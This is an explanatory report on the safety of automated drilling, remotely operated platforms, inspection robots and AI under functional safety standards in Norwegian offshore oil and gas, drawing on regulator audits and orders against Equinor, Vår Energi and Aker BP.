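The contracts help explain why. Equinor had treated Novos as an upgrade to existing equipment, and started qualification two months after signing the purchase contract. Its agreements with the rig owners Odfjell and Transocean required Novos from 2018, before the factory test. Valaris followed in 2019 and Maersk in 2020. A contractor that doubted the system could not leave it switched off, and Equinor would have had to reopen its contracts if the tests had gone badly.

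### In the driller's cabin

The drillers on Askepott had to work with Novos and Cyberbase side by side. The two systems had separate screens with different colours and layouts, and displayed the same information, such as the weight on the bit, in different ways. To set up an operation, the drillers entered many parameters, often entering related ones in both systems. NOV had based the Novos screens on Material Design, a framework common in apps and websites but not a recognised standard for industrial control. The documentation did not show how the result met the regulations.

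Novos sometimes stopped, or did something unexpected, and the crew could not easily find out why. In several operations they also struggled to predict what a correction would do. The system was supposed to give drillers a better picture of the well, but some said they had lost their "feel" for it, or found it hard to remember the well when they were mostly monitoring.

Alarms made this worse, because the auditors saw many in Novos that had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. A driller facing many of these standing alarms can easily miss a new one. KCA Deutag's latest annual analysis had found more standing alarms than the company's own limit allowed, yet the company had not tried to reduce them since the rig entered service. The analysis probably understated the problem, because it left out some of the systems in the cabin. It also sampled only one week, and the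 company's standard did not require the rig to be drilling that week.

Other suppliers' applications could run inside Novos but had no access to its alarm system. If one of these applications detected a safety-related fault, the driller would find out only when someone at the onshore operations centre phoned.

Drillers switched to manual when they doubted that Novos was working properly or when it was too slow to meet their performance targets, which managers reviewed every morning and in some cases measured to two decimal places. The rig therefore changed modes often. At each change the driller has to know what the machines are doing, which settings apply and what the next command will cause, but the crew found these hard to read from the screens. In several modes they also had trouble returning to automatic after a failure. The crew knew little about the risk of changing modes, and neither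 the risk assessments nor the HAZOPs covered it.

The team had found the opposite problem on Transocean Enabler, another rig drilling for Equinor, which used different automation. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) quotes some people as saying that the threshold for taking manual control there was high. That crew, too, was largely unaware of the risk in changing modes. Switching often creates more chances for mistakes, but a crew that seldom switches will be out of practice when a failure forces it to take manual control.

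Training did not make up for the design. KCA Deutag's crew had taken Novos courses before the technology was finished, and the course material did not match what they later found on the rig. People who joined afterwards got little planned practice, and long periods could pass between operations that used the system. They relied on remote trainers to help set it up. Some suppliers' staff told Holen and colleagues that nobody would need training once robots arrived.

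### Faults closed on paper

KCA Deutag knew about the interface problems three years before the audit. DNV had reported them in 2019 after verifying the design of Novos. KCA Deutag registered them as a nonconformity, a breach that it had to correct, but soon closed the entry without changing anything. It cited NOV's promise to fix the faults in future versions and NOV's own analysis of whether people could operate the system in normal conditions and in a crisis. KCA Deutag did not know what that analysis contained and could not obtain it. The auditors reviewed the later versions of Novos and found mostly small changes to the graphics.

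The HAZOP of the same year was no better. It was meant to identify new hazards, including human ones, from connecting Novos to Cyberbase, but its main recommendation was that the companies work together closely and phase the system in efficiently to realise its potential. Teigen has since warned that automation can shift attention from operational risk to financial risk.

KCA Deutag had also recognised that drillers' workload could lead to mistakes. It planned an analysis of human factors (how people's abilities and limits affect their work with a system) but cancelled it, along with a measure on switching from automatic to manual. It closed the item on increased workload partly by citing an interface analysis that was scheduled for the end of 2022 and that nobody had yet done. Williams had similarly marked its valve recommendation at Geismar complete.

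DNV's verification was partly based on the assumption that others would assess the risks of operating with Novos, including the work procedures and the interaction with safety systems. Nobody had done this systematically, and Equinor had not followed up DNV's findings in its own qualification.

Equinor's explanation at the start of the Enabler audit shows how work could be missed when it was divided among companies. Equinor said the supplier had developed the technology and assessed its internal risk with a classification society (an independent body that checks ships and rigs against technical rules). The rig owner, Transocean, would assess the operational risk as the end user. This division was partly reasonable, since a rig owner knows its crew and equipment better than its client does. But Equinor had made the technology a condition of the work, and it measured Transocean partly on speed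 and on how efficiently Transocean used the automation. Equinor had never checked whether Transocean's process for managing the operational risk worked, and the regulator treated that as a breach by Equinor.

### What the factory tests left out

Equinor could cite extensive testing, including hardware-in-the-loop and factory acceptance tests. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real control equipment to a simulated rig and check how it responds. In a factory acceptance test, the buyer confirms before delivery that the hardware and software work as ordered. Engineers then commissioned the equipment on the rigs. According to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, these tests and DNV's verification dealt largely with technical functions, system integrity and the connections between components.

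A factory test can show that Novos sends the right command to the pumps, but not that a driller who has spent hours in the chair, with two sets of screens and a list of old alarms, will notice a wrong command and stop it in time. People on Transocean Enabler spent three to six hours at a stretch in the chair, and sometimes a whole shift. When asked for criteria on human or operational factors, Equinor could say only that users had taken part. Their participation may well have improved the design, but it doesn't define what result would count as failure.

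A test of safe use would put an ordinary crew in a full copy of the cabin, make the automatic sequence fail during a simulated kick, and measure how long the crew took to notice and regain control. The company would set the maximum acceptable time beforehand. Such tests are practicable, since one supplier in the study by Holen and colleagues had built a full-scale facility where crews could practise taking over from the robots used on the rig. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) argue in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* for also grading human readiness, meaning whether people can use a technology safely and effectively. Novos would have scored badly on such a scale in 2019, whatever its TRL.

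Some problems appear only when a crew drills a real well, so a company can't settle everything before first use. Equinor's plan allowed for this, with a first use followed by an evaluation on three rigs. The failure was in the decision to move from trial to general use. Equinor committed to general use in its contracts before it had criteria for judging a trial, and then went ahead without the trial.

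Even a thorough trial would have needed repeating, because Transocean Enabler received about 300 software updates and fixes, large and small, between the installation of its automation and the 2021 audit. Reviews of these changes mostly considered their internal risk, and the auditors could not establish how anyone had handled the effect of a number of them on drilling. Teigen argues that companies must keep checking the assumptions behind a system for as long as the supplier keeps developing it.

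### Two orders to Equinor

In June 2022, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Order after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) required Equinor to set criteria for Novos that matched its real conditions of use, and to show through qualification that the system met the requirements. The deadline was 1 May 2023. Equinor could keep using Novos until then, but had to put temporary measures in place by 1 October 2022 to keep the drilling acceptably safe.

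Some things had improved by June 2024, when Teigen reported regular meetings with Equinor, the rig owner and the supplier as part of work covering every rig drilling for Equinor. The supplier had prioritized making the technology more robust over adding new functions.

The qualification did not advance. Havtil held three meetings on the case in 2023 and repeatedly asked Equinor to clarify its criteria and explain how they represented real use. It then learned through other work that Novos was spreading to more mobile rigs, and called the company to another meeting on 12 September 2025. Equinor said it had chosen to keep Novos at TRL 4, so the qualification had not changed since the audit. Havtil (2025) called the use of Novos on additional facilities a serious breach of the regulations.

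Crews had been drilling with the system for years, but its official grade still described it as awaiting first use. Havtil does not say why Equinor chose that grade. Equinor may have been candid, since it had not done the work to justify a higher grade, but in that case it had no basis for adding rigs. Havtil names five facilities that were using Novos in 2022, fewer than the eight in the audit report, and does not explain the difference.

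Havtil issued its second order on 19 December 2025. It gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to demonstrate through qualification that Novos could meet the requirements, and Equinor had to do this before any further facility used the system. The order did not require rigs already using Novos to stop. In early August 2026, Havtil's page on the order still carried no notice that Equinor had complied, and no later outcome appears to be public. Equinor may still have met the deadline, because it only has to notify Havtil.

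Neither the audit report nor the orders attribute an accident to Novos, but under Norway's precautionary approach, Equinor must still qualify the system.

A separate incident on an Equinor field shows the risk of using unqualified technology, although it did not involve automated drilling. On 23 September 2025, a crew on the rig Deepsea Bollsta was permanently plugging a well on the Troll field when water and about 930 kg of gas surged onto the rig, with 114 people on board. One person had minor injuries, and Havtil concluded that the gas could have ignited. According to Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident*, one underlying cause was the use of technology and methods that were not qualified for the purpose. Havtil ordered Equinor to review its planning of such work, including its use of new technology, and to report by 17 September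 2026.

### The order to Vår Energi

Nine days before the second Equinor order, Havtil began a three-day audit of Vår Energi, another Norwegian oil and gas producer. Havtil interviewed three managers and reviewed company documents. Vår Energi regarded both Novos and Sekal's Drilltronics as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' assessments and good experience elsewhere, and concluded that it did not need to qualify either system.

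Widespread use is a good reason to trust a product only if somebody has checked how it performed. Companies often rely on such use, and reasonably so when they buy a pump with thousands of units in service. But Equinor had put Novos on at least eight facilities without the evaluations that might have been useful to Vår Energi. Experience on one rig is also weak evidence about another with different screens, alarms and crews. Havtil had discussed these problems with Vår Energi at a meeting in 2024, and pointed out in its audit report that they also arise when companies use familiar products in a new way.

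Vår Energi accepted that three other drilling technologies needed qualification: LogiX Orchestra, wired pipe and AutoROP. It had no qualification procedure, so it used its management of change process, which was not designed to set criteria for a new technology or to test several technologies that have to work together. The company said it followed DNV's qualification guide, but it could not produce the criteria the guide calls for, and the auditors saw only general objectives. The company's risk assessments for the new technology also did not deal clearly with major accidents.

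On 5 February 2026 Havtil ordered Vår Energi to set criteria and qualify its automated drilling technologies. The terms were stricter than Equinor's.

| | Equinor, June 2022 | Equinor, December 2025 | Vår Energi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to qualify | Novos | Novos | Automated drilling technologies in general |
| Deadline | 1 May 2023 | 1 June 2026, and before use on further facilities | Before the systems are taken into use |
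| Use before qualification | Could continue, with temporary safety measures | Could continue on existing facilities only | Not permitted |
| Plan | None required | None required | Binding plan within two weeks |

Under the first order, Equinor could keep drilling with Novos even if it missed the deadline. Vår Energi cannot use its systems until it has qualified them, which gives it a commercial reason to finish the work. Havtil can also enforce this condition more easily, because an inspector only has to check whether a rig is using a system that the company has not qualified.

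The order still came late in the process. The documents Havtil reviewed included commissioning reports for Novos and Drilltronics on COSL Pioneer, one of the rigs covered by the audit, so at least some of the equipment was already on board. A company at that stage has a strong incentive to conclude that the system is good enough. It would be freer to reject a system if it set its criteria before signing the contract, but none of the three orders sets a deadline tied to purchase.

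## Remote control and robots at the Yggdrasil field

A driller aboard the Askepott rig had trouble following the automation that was running it. At Yggdrasil, about 150 km off western Norway, Aker BP plans to run a group of oil and gas platforms, some with nobody on board, from a control room in Stavanger. Havtil calls this a new operating model for Norwegian waters.

The development has three new platforms and several subsea fields, all powered from shore. Munin, which produces oil and gas, and Hugin B, which holds wells, will normally have no crew. Hugin A has drilling equipment, a process plant and living quarters. It will have a crew in its first years, but Aker BP wants to eventually leave it unstaffed for four weeks out of every six. Staff in Stavanger will normally do all the monitoring and control, although a crew on Hugin A could monitor the field.

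Aker BP (2024) named Yggdrasil a front-runner for AI in its company strategy. In *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations*, Aker BP promises AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) from the first day of operation, starting with maintenance and planning. Neither use is part of live operations, but both matter more on an empty platform. Maintenance predictions help decide when people next visit, and a fault that the model misses may stay hidden until they do.

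On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled the state's approval of the Yggdrasil development invalid because the impact assessment had left out emissions from burning the oil and gas. Little, Pedersen and colleagues reported in *Campaigners hail landmark Norway ruling against oil licences* that the energy ministry must reassess the approval but that the ruling does not automatically end it. On the day of the ruling, production was still planned to start in 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Erfolg für Klimaschützer in Oslo* (2026).

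### The case for an empty platform

Offshore crews sleep a short walk from equipment full of oil and gas. Keeping people off the platform protects them from explosions more reliably than any alarm, procedure or training course. Process-safety engineers have long preferred removing people from a hazard to protecting them while they are near it.

The benefit depends on what work people do when they return. If the same crew staffed Hugin A for only two weeks out of six, they would spend two-thirds fewer hours exposed. But maintenance would build up over the four empty weeks, and the crew would have to do it in the other two. Maintenance can involve lifting heavy loads and opening pipework, which are among the more dangerous jobs on a platform, so the risk would fall by less than two-thirds. Each visit also adds a journey. Workers on Munin, for example, will stay on an accommodation vessel and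 cross to the platform by gangway.

Robots could reduce the number of visits. In its technical report *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (2025), the automation supplier Yokogawa expects robots to improve safety by taking over hazardous and repetitive inspections, and also cites a shortage of skilled workers. Yokogawa has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the safety argument is sound if the robots find what a person would have found.

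Remote control makes the platforms more dependent on equipment that used to matter less. If the power supply from shore or the data link fails, staff in Stavanger may be unable to see or control the platforms. Havtil therefore wants the safety systems to be robust and independent enough to bring a platform to a safe state during such a failure.

### What the May audit found

Havtil audited the project from 26 to 29 May (Havtil, 2026). Its team examined the operational technology, data links and emergency shutdown system, and how people would work with the automation in the control room. The team found four nonconformities, and Havtil gave Aker BP until 31 August to explain how it would correct them.

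Aker BP told the auditors that its process shutdown functions use no readings from the control system or the subsea sensors, so a fault in those readings should not disable the shutdown as well.

The first nonconformity concerned the emergency disconnect function. Havtil left its reasons for the finding out of the public report, citing an exemption in Norway's freedom of information law for details that could help someone commit a crime. That exemption and the audit's scope suggest a connection with cybersecurity, but Havtil has not confirmed one.

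The second concerned automated sequences, which Aker BP calls One Button Startup. A person in the control room starts a sequence, and the control system carries out the steps, such as opening valves in the right order. The project had identified about 1,800 sequences, most of them for wells. Havtil does not describe them as AI, but they come under the same qualification rule as Novos.

Aker BP had not assessed whether its digital systems were new technology or familiar technology used in a new way, so it had no qualification criteria for how people would work with them. The auditors learned the design criteria for the sequences mostly by word of mouth. Each sequence was to be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state. Aker BP could not show how the project had made these criteria formal requirements, or how it had checked them beyond running individual sequences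 in a simulator.

The simulator had helped find faults early, but Aker BP had not tested what staff would face when several sequences ran at once, and had set no criteria for this. Two sequences that are easy to follow separately can be confusing together, for example if both stop halfway and need a decision. With 1,800 sequences, there are about 1.6 million possible pairs. Nobody could test them all, and most would never run together, so the company needs a rule for choosing which combinations to test and a limit on how many sequences one person may supervise at once.

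The third nonconformity was that Aker BP had built the control room and decided how many people would staff it, but could not show that it had based the design on adequate, up-to-date studies of human factors and risk. When the auditors asked for these, they received a human factors analysis and a CRIOP review, both from 2024. CRIOP is a method for checking whether a control room suits the people who must handle normal work and emergencies in it. The review barely covered the new digital tools or the sequences, and it recommended another CRIOP, which Aker BP planned to do once the platforms were operating. Other information was on an online whiteboard, but the company could not point to documented analyses there that had informed its decisions.

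By then, changing the size of the team or the shape of the room will be expensive, and the room already had a noise problem that could be detected without a live plant. Support staff sit next to the control-room staff in an open area, behind a partition that can be closed but does not dampen sound. The auditors could clearly hear conversations from the neighbouring area, and Aker BP had not analysed the noise or decided when the partition should be shut. The operating model relies on help from these support staff, but the company had also set no criteria for when the control room should call on them.

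The fourth nonconformity concerned employee participation. Norwegian employees elect safety delegates to represent them on health and safety. Some delegates had worked on the new digital tools, but as users, not as delegates. One had helped with the control room as a delegate, but that was some time ago, and none had done so since. Havtil found that delegates had taken no part in assessing how all the new systems together would affect the safety of control-room work.

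Users and safety delegates raise different questions. A user can tell the designers whether a screen is clear, while a safety delegate can ask whether two people can manage all the screens during an emergency, and can raise it with management if they can't. Delegates had already raised concerns about the noise. In *Follow-up of artificial intelligence and safety*, the regulator Havtil had asked companies to show its 2025 letter on AI to employees' representatives as well as managers. Three months before the Yggdrasil audit, Lootz listed weak participation among the common faults in AI projects.

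Nobody is producing oil with these systems yet, which gives Aker BP one advantage that Equinor lacks with Novos. Aker BP can still write criteria and test the sequences against them before the first well starts, although changing the staffing would be harder.

### Two people watching three platforms

Two people in Stavanger will eventually monitor and run the whole field and deal with faults and accidents. A 2025 workload analysis for Aker BP found that this could be mentally demanding and that the staff could face conflicting tasks. It identified high workload as a risk even though it assumed that the digital tools and new control functions, which were still under development, would work as intended. The workload would presumably be heavier if the tools failed, which is also when the staff matter most as a barrier against accidents.

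Experiments suggest two reasons to doubt that barrier. The first is that people can stop checking for themselves when a computer is checking for them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with only gauges and some with a computer aid that also alerted them to events. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of the events it failed to flag, although the gauges showed those events correctly. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events.

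The other reason is competing work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two tasks by hand in half-hour sessions while monitoring a third that was automated. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability, whether high or low, missed many more of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the automation was their only task, volunteers caught its failures very well. Two people supervising several sequences across three platforms are much closer to the volunteers who had three tasks.

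Neither experiment took place in a control room. Professional staff know their plant far better than a student knows a simulator, and they have colleagues and alarms to help. But they may wait months for a failure, while the volunteers met one every few minutes, and rare events are harder to catch. The experiments are good evidence that monitoring gets worse in these conditions, but the percentages are not suitable for a risk calculation for Stavanger. HSE's planned research on people in major-hazard industries who hand over some of their thinking to AI may provide better figures.

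Lootz's February 2026 presentation suggests what a company would have to provide before it could rely on a "human in the loop". Besides the clear and timely results that Havtil already called for in its letter, Lootz asks that the person understand when the system will and will not work, and that someone review decisions afterwards as well as monitor them live. A company could test most of this before start-up by simulating a gas leak on Munin while the same two people are starting wells on Hugin A, and timing their response.

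Experience at another field shows that an onshore control room also needs attention after it opens. In March 2026 Havtil audited Equinor's onshore control room for the Valemon field. Offshore reported five nonconformities, including inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems and a failure to update the screens staff use to control the plant. The firewater system, which has to work whether or not anyone is on board, responded too slowly.

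### Robots and unlisted AI

Aker BP has tested an inspection robot on Edvard Grieg, a platform it already runs. Staff in Stavanger steered the robot remotely and scheduled rounds that it completed on its own, taking photographs and temperature and gas readings. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* presents the test as confirmation that the robot can inspect a platform by itself. Aker BP plans to use robots on Hugin A, first with a crew on board and later without one.

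The company is also trying a robot on Fenris, an unmanned platform whose reservoir is under high pressure and temperature, and expects the lessons to carry over to Munin. According to Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026), it will judge the trial by reliability and availability, ease of use, effects on health and safety, and cost, and will also look closely at what does not work. This is a better start than Equinor made with Novos, since the company has named its criteria before deciding on wider use. For leak detection, though, the most important criterion is the share of leaks the robot misses, broken down by leak size and wind conditions. "Reliability" might include that, or it might mean only that the robot completes its rounds. Operators can measure the share in a trial by releasing small, controlled amounts of a harmless test gas and counting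 how many releases the robot finds.

Havtil has since audited the use of AI at Yggdrasil. PetroTimes, a Vietnamese energy news outlet, reported that the regulator found breaches of the rules on qualifying technology and on identifying and managing the risks of the planned robots. Havtil had not yet published the details, so it is unclear whether the breaches concerned leak detection, the robots' movement around the plant or something else. The audit is one of a series in 2026 on how companies manage AI risk and qualify new technology.

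An earlier Havtil survey found that many companies do not fully know which AI systems they are developing, buying or using, including AI inside suppliers' products and services. Some companies do keep a register of their AI systems, with someone responsible for each. PetroTimes gives no figures, so it is unclear whether "many" means a handful of companies or most of the industry.

An incomplete list undermines every other duty. Suppose a supplier delivers a compressor with monitoring software, and an update adds a learned model that determines which vibrations trigger a warning. If the company does not know about the model, it will not qualify the model, train anyone to question it or check it for drift.

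Such a list will be hard to keep at Yggdrasil. The project has many purchased equipment packages, and each supplier is responsible for its own subcontractors. The May audit found that suppliers' maturity in cybersecurity varied, and that Aker BP sometimes had to step in. Aker BP can't assume that a supplier that needs help with cybersecurity will disclose every model in its product. Aker BP also intends to share data with its suppliers' AI agents. Those agents may influence maintenance on the platforms even though Aker BP doesn't own them, so a useful list must also cover advice from outside the company.

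### A leak the robot misses

Suppose gas begins to seep from a pipe joint during one of Hugin A's uncrewed periods. The robot passes on its daily round, but the wind carries the gas away from its sensor, so it reports normal readings. On a crewed platform, someone walking past might have heard or smelled the leak.

If the robot finds nine out of ten such leaks on each round, and the rounds are independent, the probability of missing this one three days running is one in a thousand. But if the joint is behind a steel beam and the robot always takes the same route, it may miss the leak on every round. The company needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and it could not learn that from an average detection rate.

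These barriers would remain on a typical offshore platform:

| Barrier | Who must act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gas detectors | Nobody, if they start the shutdown automatically | Too little gas reaches a detector |
| Monitoring from shore | The two people in Stavanger | The leak is too small to change the pressure noticeably, and the robot has reported nothing wrong |
| Emergency shutdown, which closes valves and can vent the gas safely | Nobody after automatic detection; otherwise the control-room staff | Nothing triggers it, or a command from shore does not arrive |
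| Ignition control, which keeps sparks and hot surfaces away from gas | Maintenance staff, before the leak; automatic systems during it | Faulty or wrongly classified equipment, possibly including the robot |
| Firewater and fire-resistant walls | Nobody, if the pumps start automatically | The water arrives too late |

A large leak should soon set off the fixed detectors, whatever the robot reports. The robot matters most for small leaks that stay below the detectors' threshold. If the robot misses one, the only other chance of finding it early is a person in Stavanger who has just received an all-clear. Aker BP could reduce the risk of missing such a leak by showing staff where the robot has not measured, instead of a single green light for the whole round.

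Ignition control works only if people maintain it. In March 2026 Havtil audited the ventilation and exhaust systems on Edvard Grieg, which help to keep gas away from anything that could ignite it. Havtil's *Aker BP Edvard Grieg HVAC and exhaust systems* (2026) lists eight nonconformities, including poor follow-up of a safety function. These findings concern an older platform and are weak evidence about the equipment on Hugin A, but they show that a barrier can deteriorate even when people are on the platform to notice.

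If Hugin A exploded while no one was aboard, the explosion would destroy equipment and perhaps pollute the sea. People would be at risk when a crew arrived for its two weeks, or when someone travelled out early to investigate an odd reading. Before they board, the person in charge must decide whether the platform is free of gas. The robot's reports of no gas would be the most recent evidence from close to the equipment, and they would be wrong. A safe procedure would therefore require other evidence, such as past readings from the fixed detectors and a check with portable instruments by the first people on board.

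Munin poses a further problem because its gangway is both the way in and an escape route. If a crew went to repair a leak that the robot had missed, the gas could be between them and the accommodation vessel. Havtil audited the platform and the vessel together in April and May 2026. Its *Tilsynsrapport Aker BP Munin og SOV beredskap, telekommunikasjon, teknisk sikkerhet og logistikk* lists as the first nonconformity that Aker BP's management system had no formal criterion for the acceptable risk of losing this escape route to gas.

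## Functional safety standards and AI

The emergency shutdown on Hugin A must work even if the robot and the two people in Stavanger miss a leak. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment like this acting correctly when needed. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the usual approach. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety equipment in every industry, and manufacturers follow it when they develop sensors and logic units. IEC 61511 adapts the approach for companies that specify, install, test and modify safety systems in process plants.

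### What a safety integrity level means

A safety function is an action against a particular hazard, such as closing the hot-water valve when the pressure in a vessel passes 20 bar. The function includes the sensor, the logic and the valve, because a stuck valve would make it fail even if the logic were correct. The company works out how much the function must reduce the risk and gives the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that a plant rarely needs, each level is a range for the probability of failure on demand, which in this example is the probability that the function fails when the pressure passes 20 bar.

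| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Much of this probability comes from faults that nobody notices until the next test. Suppose the valve jams about once in 50 years and staff test it every year. A jam stays hidden for six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. If the company relies on AI predictions to justify testing only every two years, that figure doubles to 2%, which is enough on its own to limit the function to SIL 1.

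A jammed valve is a random fault. Parts wear out at unpredictable moments, but at a rate engineers can measure, and a second valve adds protection. If each valve fails independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or maintenance, and appears whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second gives no protection against it.

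Engineers have no agreed way to calculate the probability of a systematic fault in software. Markussen and colleagues explain that the standards instead prescribe how people must specify, write, check and test software, with stricter rules at each higher SIL. The rules also cover the operating system and communication software. Engineers who follow them then treat the remaining chance of software failure as negligible compared with that of hardware failure. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism, but safety standards in other industries also use it for lack of a better method.

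The errors of a learned model are mostly systematic. If its training data lack a certain kind of upset, the model is likely to get that upset wrong every time. The methods prescribed in functional safety standards don't suit such models well, for reasons set out in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Training data take the place of a written specification, so reviewers have no list of requirements to check the model against. Adding data to deal with one hazard may also change how the model responds to another. Engineers normally design software tests partly around the program's structure, but the structure of a neural network doesn't correspond to anything recognisable in the plant.

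### Counting the layers

Layers of protection analysis, the method Chambers tried on a factory vehicle, shows what a company loses when one AI model does several jobs. Suppose something pushes the pressure in a vessel dangerously high once every ten years. The control system fails to correct it 1 time in 10, staff fail to respond properly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the safety system fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the expected number of ruptures per year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one every 100,000 years.

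Now suppose the same model adjusts the hot water and advises staff about alarms. If it mistakes a real rise in pressure for a faulty sensor, it will leave the heat on and tell the staff that the alarm is false. The company can therefore count only one of those two layers, and the estimate becomes one rupture in 10,000 years. If the model itself causes the upset by opening the valve too far, the company can count neither layer, because both depend on that model.

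| Role of the AI model | Protection the company can count | Estimated ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Control, alarm response and safety system | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Drives control and alarm advice | One of those two layers, and the safety system | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Drives both and can cause the upset | The safety system only | 1 in 1,000 years |

The safety system is the same in all three rows, but the last estimate is a hundred times worse than the first. To make up the difference with the safety system alone, the company would need one that fails once in 10,000 demands, which is two SILs higher. It would probably be cheaper to give staff an alarm that has its own sensor and is kept separate from the model's advice.

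Discarding a whole layer is a cautious convention, because the model might control the vessel badly and still give sound advice, leaving the staff some chance of stepping in. If the staff failed in half of the cases where control had failed, the second estimate would be one rupture in 20,000 years. But the company would need evidence for that fraction from cases in which the model was already wrong.

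The third estimate, however, may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the AI causes an upset only once in ten years. Markussen and colleagues note that the standards Norway's regulator cites require a company to assume that a control function without a SIL has a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If the model caused one upset a year, the estimate would be one rupture in 100 years.

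### How far testing can go

A company might hope to regain some of this credit by testing the model. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 100 demands, it would need about 300 independent tests without a failure. If the true failure probability were exactly 0.01, the chance of passing all *n* tests would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 tests. Showing that the failure probability is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails one test, the first requirement rises from about 300 tests to more than 470.

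A plant that has one upset every ten years would take 3,000 years to produce 300 of them, so nearly all the tests have to be simulations. A company could run 3,000 simulated upsets fairly easily, but the formula assumes that each test is drawn independently from the demands the plant will actually face. Three hundred runs of the same upset with slightly different starting pressures are closer to one test than to 300. An upset that nobody thought of will be missing from both the training data and the tests.

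TR 5469 likewise states that any statistical claim holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data the system meets in service. It also suggests including rare, severe events in the tests more often than they occur naturally. This makes the tests better at finding faults, but the share of tests the model fails is no longer its failure rate in service, and engineers have to correct for the difference.

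Retraining produces a different model, so the 300 passes apply only to the old version. The company must either repeat the tests or show that the change cannot affect the result. Passing the same 300 tests again is weak evidence if the developers used earlier failures on them to improve the model, because the model may have learned just those cases. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, therefore advises companies to keep training and test data independent, possibly by using separate teams.

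Changed conditions have a similar effect. Suppose the plant starts using a new feedstock that accounts for 5% of upsets, and the model fails in half of those. Its overall failure probability is then at least 2.5%, more than twice the limit, even though the earlier test results are still correct for the old feedstock.

TR 5469 distinguishes two forms of this problem. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a replacement sensor has a different offset. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if a machine now runs faster, people need to be farther from it, so the same distance reading may no longer be safe. Software that monitors for unusual inputs may catch data drift but miss concept drift.

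If a model keeps learning while it runs, its test evidence starts to go out of date immediately. The IET considers learning that can affect safety inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because engineers must assess every change and recheck the system before it returns to service. When DNV launched its AI guidance in 2023, it warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years.

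Engineers have never relied on testing alone for ordinary safety software. They also review the design at each stage, which lets them rule out faults that no test happened to trigger. The IET thinks tests alone are unlikely to demonstrate the reliability the standards require. The amount of testing needed supports this view, since demonstrating SIL 4, the highest level, would take at least 30,000 representative demands without a failure.

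### Sorting AI by its job and its technology

TR 5469 provides a way to decide how much of this burden should apply to a particular system. It first classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make the decision | Shuts off the heat |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, unable to make the decision | Checks the pressure sensor for faults |
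| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Generates the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | Suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Runs the vessel close to its pressure limit, so the shutdown has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Forecasts energy use on an isolated computer |

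It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing standards, as with a simple formula whose few parameters an expert can check. Existing standards cover only part of what Class II needs, but additional methods can supply the rest. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can include technology from more than one class, since the code libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

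At levels A to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs extra requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, any class is acceptable if the separation holds. This is the only level at which the model may keep learning in operation.

Level C is the most useful part of the scheme for process plants. If an optimiser holds the pressure nearer the limit, the shutdown has to act more often, even if the optimiser runs on its own computer and has no connection to the shutdown. A company therefore cannot justify level D by separate hardware alone.

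The committee presents the scheme as an example and sets no binding requirements. The scheme is also less help with the hardest decision, telling Class II from Class III, because it gives no firm test. That decision is crucial for a neural network that detects kicks. If the network is Class II, the developer must still work out what the "appropriate set of requirements" is. Norwegian companies face much the same gap under Havtil's letter.

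ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A technical specification can set requirements, but the two bodies generally use one when there is not yet enough agreement for a full standard. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. Companies are to use the specification alongside the existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

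In 2024 the IET said that ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was planned for publication in 2026. Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project entry, and no part appears to have been published since.

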